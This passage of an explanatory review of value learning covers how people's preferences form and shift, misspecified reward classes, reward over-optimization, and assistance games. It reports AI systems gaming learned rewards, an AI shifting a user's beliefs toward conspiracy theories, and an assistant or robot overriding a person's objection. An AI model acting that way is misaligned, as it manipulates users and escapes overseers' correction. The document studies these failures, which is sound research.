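Hanneke and colleagues assume that the target changes independently of the questions, but asking people questions can itself change the target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering. People like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. After a choice, they tend to value the option they picked more than before, especially if their original preference was weak.

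An AI system that interacts with someone for months has many more opportunities to change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, the total from exposing him is positive from the third step on. If only his initial opinion counts, the system leaves him alone, but if he had started as a believer, it would also keep him from changing his mind.

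Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. They find that each rule either rewards influence the person may not want or is impractically cautious. One rule allows an action only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule allows only doing nothing.

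An observer could know both of Bob's reward functions perfectly and still not know which one represents his values. The same rewards could also describe a case where the system encourages Bob to take up a difficult subject that he dreads now and would love later, and many people would approve of that influence. So what a learner should aim for depends on a judgement about which changes are legitimate.

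*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system tied closely to people's past preferences becomes less and less suitable as society changes. Kanwal and Tran propose studying how systems influence people's preferences, so that designers ask whether people would endorse the way their preferences are developing.

Assuming that preferences are stable over time also restricts the class. We could make them stable by definition, by treating "ice cream today" and "ice cream tomorrow" as different options. But if someone's liking for ice cream can depend on the date in any way at all, today's answer doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

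### A narrow class and a wide one

Suppose Omar needs exactly one nut for every bolt and has no use for spares. Bolts and nuts are complements, so his utility is the smaller of the two quantities. He always has 12 to spend, and on three equally common kinds of day he faces these prices:

| Price of a bolt | Price of a nut | Omar buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 of each |
| 1 | 2 | 4 of each |
| 2 | 1 | 4 of each |

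Suppose an observer assumes that Omar's utility is linear. A buyer with linear utility is willing to buy both goods only if the ratio of their values equals the ratio of their prices. A linear utility function can therefore explain Omar's purchases on at most one of the three kinds of day, so even the best fit is wrong two-thirds of the time, however many purchases the observer sees. If a bolt then costs 1 and a nut costs 3, every best-fitting linear function predicts that Omar will buy 12 bolts and no nuts, a basket that is worthless to him, but he actually buys 3 of each.

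The observer could instead allow every increasing utility function. This class includes Omar's, but the observer can't use it to make a useful prediction at the new prices. Every basket that costs 12, from 12 bolts and no nuts to 4 nuts and no bolts, is consistent with his earlier purchases. An observer who assumed fixed proportions would get the right answer after one purchase, but only by knowing in advance that the goods were complements.

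The same trade-off appears in the general bounds. Without realizability, the error on new questions is at most about

$$\eta + \sqrt{d/m},$$

where η is the error of the best candidate, $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is the number of answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A wider class usually has a smaller η and a larger $d$. The table compares two imaginary classes.

| Class | Bound with 10,000 answers | Bound with 1,000,000 answers |
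|---|---|---|
| Narrow: η = 10%, $d$ = 10 | 13% | 10% |
| Wide: η = 2%, $d$ = 1,000 | 34% | 5% |

Which class is better depends on how much data there is. If $d$ is infinite, the bound is useless with any amount.

Economists have begun to measure this trade-off with real choices. A model's completeness is the share of the predictable variation in people's choices that it captures. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, added a measure of restrictiveness, which is high if a model fits most randomly generated data badly. The random data need only satisfy basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. Unlike VC dimension, this measure doesn't require anyone to work out a model's implications mathematically (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). A new free parameter makes a model more complete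 but less restrictive, and researchers can check whether the gain in completeness justifies the loss of restrictiveness.

Sometimes a narrow class sacrifices little predictive accuracy. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) tests a compact model in which people make more mistakes when two options are harder to compare. The model captures most of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and between earlier and later payments, and 70 per cent of it in choices between options with several attributes. Much of what people value seems closer to the last case, since a job or a place to live has many attributes.

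### Settling for the best candidate

One response is to accept that the class does not contain people's true values and rely on agnostic guarantees. These ensure that, with enough data, the learner will probably predict behaviour almost as well as the best predictor in the class. But the candidate that predicts behaviour best can still be badly wrong about what people want.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give a small example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer, so the class of candidate rewards depends on what the language model can express.

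Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the language model has one adjustable number, α. The model can only give them rewards of α, −α and 0, respectively. If α is positive, the first answer ranks highest and the second lowest. If α is negative, the order is reversed. Neither matches the true order, in which the second answer is best and the third is worst.

People follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but they compare the first answer with the third much more often than the other pairs. To match those comparisons, training makes α positive, which puts the best answer last. This happens once the common pair appears about 3.7 times as often as each of the others. If it appears ten times as often, the learned ranking correctly predicts the more popular answer in 83 per cent of comparisons, and no other candidate does better. The agnostic guarantee therefore holds, but even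 unlimited data would not correct the ranking.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, without realizability, a method may converge to a "pseudotarget" that depends on the method and need not be close to the best policy. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to DPO, which widens the class in a controlled way. In their tests on language models, the new version matched people's preferences better than ordinary DPO did.

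The harm from assuming a wrong class also depends on where the class is wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) considers a learner that repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. If the best linear function can be off by a fixed amount anywhere, known methods may keep losing some reward at every step. The paper instead allows larger errors for worse options, as long as the function is accurate near the best one. Under this condition, the average loss can shrink to zero. Omar's case doesn't meet the condition, because a linear function is wrong about his best baskets.

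A learner can also assume that the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than their values, belongs to a known class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) distinguishes between assuming this of the demonstrator's policy and assuming it of the reward function. If only the policy is restricted, the reward function can be anything. The learner may then be able to imitate the demonstrator, but it learns little about what the demonstrator values.

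### Very flexible models

Neural networks seem to avoid the dilemma. Large networks, including reward models with far more parameters than training comparisons, often predict new answers well. Yet a large enough network can fit any pattern of answers to its training questions, which means that it shatters them. The VC bound then does not guarantee that it will predict new answers better than guessing.

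This doesn't contradict the theory, because the VC bound covers the hardest target in the class and the hardest distribution of questions. Training tends to find some kinds of function that fit the data rather than others, and people's choices seem to have enough structure for this to work. Nobody has a complete explanation of why it works as well as it does.

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) compares two procedures that use language models to choose formulas for predicting how much money people consider equivalent to a lottery. In one theory, rank-dependent utility, people give some probabilities too much or too little weight. With 100 made-up observations, the less flexible procedure used this theory in 92 per cent of its fits and the more flexible one in 10 per cent. With real data, both used it every time and predicted about equally well. The wider choice of formulas did no harm there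 because people's choices fitted a narrow set of them.

Such successes are evidence about the kinds of choice researchers have tested. A network that predicts these well may still be wrong about unfamiliar options, and the VC bound doesn't limit its error on them. Using a flexible network also doesn't help distinguish between reward functions that predict the same behaviour.

### Testing whether someone belongs to a class

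The observer could test whether Omar has linear utility instead of assuming it. If Omar makes no mistakes, two purchases at different price ratios are enough to reject linear utility. No number of purchases can prove that he needs exactly one nut per bolt, because he might still take a few spare bolts if nuts became a hundred times more expensive.

In *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, Gauthier and colleagues developed "probably approximately correct" tests for classes that are hard to test exactly. One such class contains buyers who respond to any increase in their budget by buying more of everything in the same proportion. A graph of such a buyer's purchases of a good against their budget is a straight line. To test whether a buyer belongs to this class, the observer finds a smooth demand function that matches the data and measures how much its graphs curve. With enough purchases,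 this function is probably close to the buyer's own. If the graphs curve more than the remaining error could explain, the observer rejects the class.

The test wrongly rejects a member of the class with probability at most δ, and its probability of rejecting any given non-member approaches 1 as the data grow. But it never proves that someone is or isn't in the class. Gauthier and colleagues accept this small risk of error partly because it makes tests fast, whereas the exact test is NP-hard for some classes.

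Passing a test means little when there is little data. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) compare an irrational shopper who passes after ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. They calculate how many purchases are enough to reject, with high probability, anyone whose demand differs from the class by more than ε on average. Passing with that much data is good evidence that the person is within ε of the class. In their simulations, detecting small departures from utility maximization took large samples, even though prices varied more than they usually do in real data.

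Being within ε of the class is enough to predict purchases at similar prices but not to infer values, because people who behave almost identically can have very different reward functions, as Skalse and Abate showed. The calculation also requires a known limit on how abruptly purchases change with prices and income, so the observer has to assume that someone belongs to a wider class to test whether they belong to a narrow one. It isn't clear what the corresponding limit would be for moral choices.

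### Are human values too complex to learn?

A common argument in AI safety is that human values are too complex for a machine to learn. People care about honesty, humour, fairness, privacy and much else, with many exceptions, and no short formula seems to cover them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support the premise that values are complex by pointing out that even a single concept can require a complicated judgement. For example, to decide whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

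Complexity alone doesn't make a utility function unlearnable. Suppose the class contains only two candidates, both extremely complicated. One error-free answer to a question on which they disagree is enough to tell them apart. The difficulty of learning depends on how many candidates the class contains and how they differ.

Complexity does matter if the learner has no such list and must consider every function up to a certain length. There are at most $2^K$ functions with descriptions of $K$ bits. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions fits $m$ random answers with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding this up over all the functions shows that

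$$m = \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

error-free answers are enough to rule out all the bad ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. If someone's values took a million bits to describe, about as much as the text of a short book, 69 million answers would be enough for an error of 1 per cent. The number is finite, but a person who answered a question every ten seconds without sleeping would need 22 years, and their values would probably change in the meantime.

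A learner can need far fewer answers if it already knows most of what people have in common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned approximate versions of many evaluative concepts from text, and that choices alone might not reveal these concepts. If a person's values were a weighted sum of 1,000 concepts the learner already had, the realizable PAC formula would give about 100,000 answers for the same error, ignoring constants. Answers from similar people could reduce the number further.

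This saving also depends on realizability. The learner's concept of honesty has to match the person's, and the person has to combine concepts by adding them up. If the person also cares about something that none of the 1,000 concepts captures, more answers will improve the weights on the existing concepts but won't supply the missing one.

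## AI systems that act on learned values

A learned utility function can predict most of a person's choices and still be unsafe to maximize, because a system that searches for the option with the highest learned utility tends to find one whose utility the function overestimates.

### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Suppose a system has learned to predict how someone would rank 200 holiday flats. It puts 199 of them in the right order but ranks the worst flat first, perhaps because its photographs are unusually flattering. Of the 19,900 possible pairs of flats, the system is wrong only about the 199 that include the worst one. It therefore correctly predicts 99 per cent of the person's choices between two flats, but if it books the flat it ranks highest, it will book the worst of the 200.

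The damage depends on how many flats the system considers. Suppose it considers a random selection and books the flat it ranks highest. The table shows the average true rank of the flat it books, from 1 (worst) to 200 (best).

| Flats considered | Average true position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.5 |
| 2 | 133 |
| 13 | 175 |
| 50 | 148 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 1 |

A search of 13 flats gives the best result on average. A search of 100 is no better than booking at random.

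PAC bounds limit the error on cases drawn like the training data, but the option a search selects is not drawn that way. Taking the highest-ranked of $n$ random flats can make a particular flat up to $n$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw. If a fraction $\eta$ of flats are badly overrated, the chance of booking one is therefore at most $n\eta$. Here $\eta$ is 1/200, so the bound is 1 per cent for two flats and 100 per cent for all 200. A system that searched a billion plans would need an error rate well below one in a billion for this bound to help. Reaching that error rate would take billions of answers, since the number needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

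When a learned reward partly measures something irrelevant, the one option it misranks can easily be the worst, as in the example of the flats. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible answers to a prompt, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives each of the first two answers 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent of the time. The learned reward is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant score, which is 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for the three answers. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which rank the two common answers correctly but put the rare, worst answer first. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case of irrelevant scoring in practice, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

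### Measuring over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a system keeps raising its learned reward without getting better, or while getting worse. To measure it, researchers usually use a large reward model in place of people. They train a smaller reward model on labels from the large one, train a language model to score highly on the smaller one, and check whether the language model's scores on the large one also rise.

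Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models from the Qwen and Llama families on learned rewards. They built one reward model from each family, and both predicted 79.8 per cent of new comparisons correctly. They defined true quality by the scores of large models. After 600 training steps, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality rose at first and then levelled off. It hardly fell, probably because a penalty kept the language models close to their starting point.

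The two reward models were equally accurate, yet they led to opposite faults. The researchers asked language models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Models trained on the Qwen reward invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The Llama reward reduced invention to 17 per cent in one language model and 30 per cent in the other, but these two models also left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10 and 21 per cent before.

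In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the share of correct answers from a model trained on legal questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45, while the model's reward rose.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

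where $M$ is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ limits how far the trained model may move from the original, measured by KL divergence. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. If $K$ is large, doubling the bound takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons. An increase from a thousand to a trillion would do it, leaving $p$ and constants aside.

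The proof assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The predicted curve still explained at least 94 per cent of the variation in the highest true reward they reached. They recommend letting $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because optimizing harder than the data support risks over-optimization.

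Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimized model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* what happens when a system is extremely good at maximizing its reward function. A robot that moves its joints at random will probably fall over and do little harm. An extremely capable robot that maximizes a random reward function could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between these two cases.

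They prove that a reward function which avoids catastrophe must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,w)$$

bits of information about what people want. Here $v$ is the threshold, and $w$ is slightly more than the average value of maximizing a random reward function. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $w$. The number $p$ now measures how achievable outcomes are. It is the probability that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome makes this highest. A small $p$ makes the requirement large because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the reward function has to be right about many of them.

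Suppose $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is about 4 bits, and the reward function needs at least 4 billion bits. An answer to "A or B?" supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 billion answers to supply them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's reward function could need millions or billions of terabytes.

These figures depend on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. Real preferences have far more structure. For example, someone who dislikes one power cut will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into known clusters of equal value, but they still treat different clusters as independent. The theorem also counts information from every source, including the text that language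 models learn from, which contains a great deal about what people want. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the requirement can be enormous than that it is enormous for human values.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a reward function with very little information can be useful if the system doesn't optimize it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and the search of 13 flats is an example. The theorem shows that a suitable reward function and level of optimization exist, but it doesn't give developers a method for finding them.

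### Bounded tasks and ambitious value learning

A system that does a bounded task needs to know only the preferences that matter for that task, in situations much like those where people have already made choices. Ambitious value learning needs a utility function good enough to let a system outperform people in general. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited data and computing power, including the ability to put people in any simulated situation, with fake memories, to see what they would do. This sets aside several practical problems that a real system would have to deal with, including that the learned function may fail in new situations and that the system might act on it before it is accurate.

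Google Maps route recommendations show how well inverse reinforcement learning can work on a bounded task. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward model learned from 110 million trips. Most of the model's 360 million parameters adjust the reward for individual stretches of road. The model improved route quality by 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers, compared with a system that chose the fastest route after applying hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

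"Quality" here means how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 43 to 50 per cent of trips. This measures prediction, so it doesn't show whether travellers were happier with their routes. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions.

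Route choice is a favourable case because the map shows where each turn leads and the traveller has entered the destination. The system can recommend only routes along existing roads, many of which appear in the data, so it is unlikely to find a strange one. Travellers can ignore a bad suggestion, and their next trips provide new data. Even so, models trained in one region did worse in others.

The learned rewards also don't always reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model compensated by giving that stretch a large positive reward. This reward can improve the recommendations even if no driver likes going through the gate. But if someone closed the gate and the map correctly showed it as closed to traffic, the same reward could send drivers towards it.

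A system that used these rewards to redesign Nottingham's roads would lose most of the advantages. It would compare streets that nobody has driven on, and its choices would affect people who live beside the roads as well as those who use them. Designing a city well calls for something much closer to ambitious value learning than the bounded task of recommending a route does.

### Predicting an agent in changed conditions

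An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can infer from the past behaviour of an AI agent that maximizes a known utility. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

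In the main example, a medical AI must choose between treatments A and B, with the goal that as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure affects recovery, and 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover with treatment A, and half of them recover with treatment B. If every patient also takes a new drug that guarantees good blood pressure, which treatment will the AI choose?

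The data reveal nothing about how the other 60 per cent would respond with good blood pressure. They may differ from the first group in fitness or in some other way that nobody recorded. If the AI believes that a fraction $x$ of them would recover with treatment A and a fraction $y$ with treatment B, it expects treatment A's recovery rate to be higher by

$$(0.4 + 0.6x) - (0.2 + 0.6y) = 0.2 + 0.6(x - y).$$

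This can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the AI might choose either treatment. Without the observed behaviour, the range would be −1 to 1.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action after a known change. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment B only if more than half of the patients had good blood pressure before the change, even if all patients with good blood pressure recovered with treatment A and none did with treatment B. Watching the AI in several environments further narrows the range of actions it might take. But if the AI knows that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any action from past behaviour.

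The range also widens if the AI pursues something slightly different from the utility the observer has in mind. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the official measure, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. Then the guaranteed lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the two measures could be entirely unrelated, the observer can learn nothing about the AI's choice from its behaviour.

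Developers can use inverse reinforcement learning to investigate what an AI system has learned to pursue. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of language models before and after the models were trained to avoid toxic language, and inferred a reward that would explain the change. Their method concentrates on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. When they retrained the original models with the inferred reward, toxicity fell nearly as much as with the real one. But part of the method's precision comes from requiring a wider gap between the scores of the two outputs in each difficult pair, which is an extra assumption about the reward.

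### Systems that stay uncertain about the reward

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe applies to a fixed objective, and they suggest that a system could instead keep learning what people want as it acts. Assistance games formalize this idea. The person and the system share a reward function that only the person knows, so the system treats what the person says and does as evidence about that function.

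Uncertainty about what a person wants can give such a system a reason to defer to them. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Maria, the smoker, wants to quit. Throwing away her cigarettes is worth 10 to her if she does and −10 if she doesn't, so doing it without asking is worth 2 on average. If the assistant asks first and throws them away only if she says yes, the average rises to 6 if her answer is always right, and to 5.5 if it is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

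If the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that she wants to quit, the same reasoning leads it to ignore her. When she says no, it calculates a 98 per cent chance that her answer is a mistake and throws the cigarettes away. This may help her if she does want to quit, but if the assistant is sure only because its model of her is wrong, she can no longer stop it by objecting.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person can give bad orders. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the weights is on average at least as good as always obeying, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. The robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

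The result can reverse if the true reward is not among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose a cleaning robot keeps track of time and cost but not noise. Its owner usually wants the job done quickly, but one evening orders the slow setting because a baby is asleep. The robot cannot represent this reason, so it may take the order for a mistake and use the fast setting. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

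Irrelevant extra features did little harm. The robot obeyed more than it needed to at first, but eventually reached the best possible performance. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. However, a larger class generally takes more data to learn, and the approach works only if someone thinks of including noise.

They also found a way to detect some missing features. Suppose the robot has seen only one order and picks the weights that make this order most likely. If its features are right, it should nearly always agree with the order, because no other evidence conflicts with it. The robot can therefore obey its first ten orders while checking, for each one separately, whether any weights would explain it. If no weights explain some of the orders, it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check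 when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check wouldn't detect a missing feature if the known ones could explain every order.

A later paper, *Inverse Reward Design* by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, applies the same caution to rewards that people write by hand. It treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. In a new environment, the system considers several objectives that would explain the designer's choice and avoids actions that could be bad under some of them. For example, a designer who never saw lava during training would not have thought to penalize it, so the system shouldn't conclude that lava is harmless. This method also depends on the system considering the right objective. A shutdown command can avoid that dependence if a small, separate module carries it out without consulting the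 learned reward.

### Adding written principles

AI developers supplement learned preferences with written descriptions of how their systems should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

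Models should above all be faithful to human intent. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and subject to human oversight, they should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can supply assumptions of this kind. Under this assumption, if Maria asks for help to quit smoking, the system should give her request more weight than the cigarettes she keeps buying. The value of human agency similarly bears on which ways of influencing people are acceptable, a question that Bob's two reward functions left open.

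Written principles still need interpretation. "Ordinarily" allows exceptions, and the five values can conflict. A model also has to learn what a word like "harm" covers, partly from text and examples that reflect other people's judgements. If developers train it with a learned reward for following the principles, it may over-optimize that reward too. Marklund and colleagues say their theorems cover objectives based on written principles, as long as those objectives depend only on outcomes. A firm boundary is different because it forbids an action whatever its results, so the system doesn't have to compare all possible outcomes to follow it. In this case, OpenAI decides where the boundaries lie.

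### Learning explicit values

Another approach names the relevant values but learns from people what each one means in practice and how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent each named value by its own reward function and a person's value system by a set of weights on these functions. Their method learns both the reward functions and the weights from comparisons and demonstrations.

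Learned values are easier to inspect when they are separated into parts than when they are combined into a single score. If a route planner had learned that someone gives safety twice the weight of speed, that person could see the weighting and correct it. They could also object that the planner's measure of safety was wrong, which would be a different error and need a different fix.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and on travellers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The values were correlated in the road network, which made it harder to learn how much weight each person gave them. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, someone who always takes it may care about saving either time or money.

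The method also assumes that people add up their values with fixed weights, which Berlin would have disputed. Someone also has to list the values in advance, so the method can have the same problem as the cleaning robot. If quiet is not on the list, a traveller who takes a longer route to avoid a noisy road will seem to care less about speed, or more about some other value that the longer route happens to serve.
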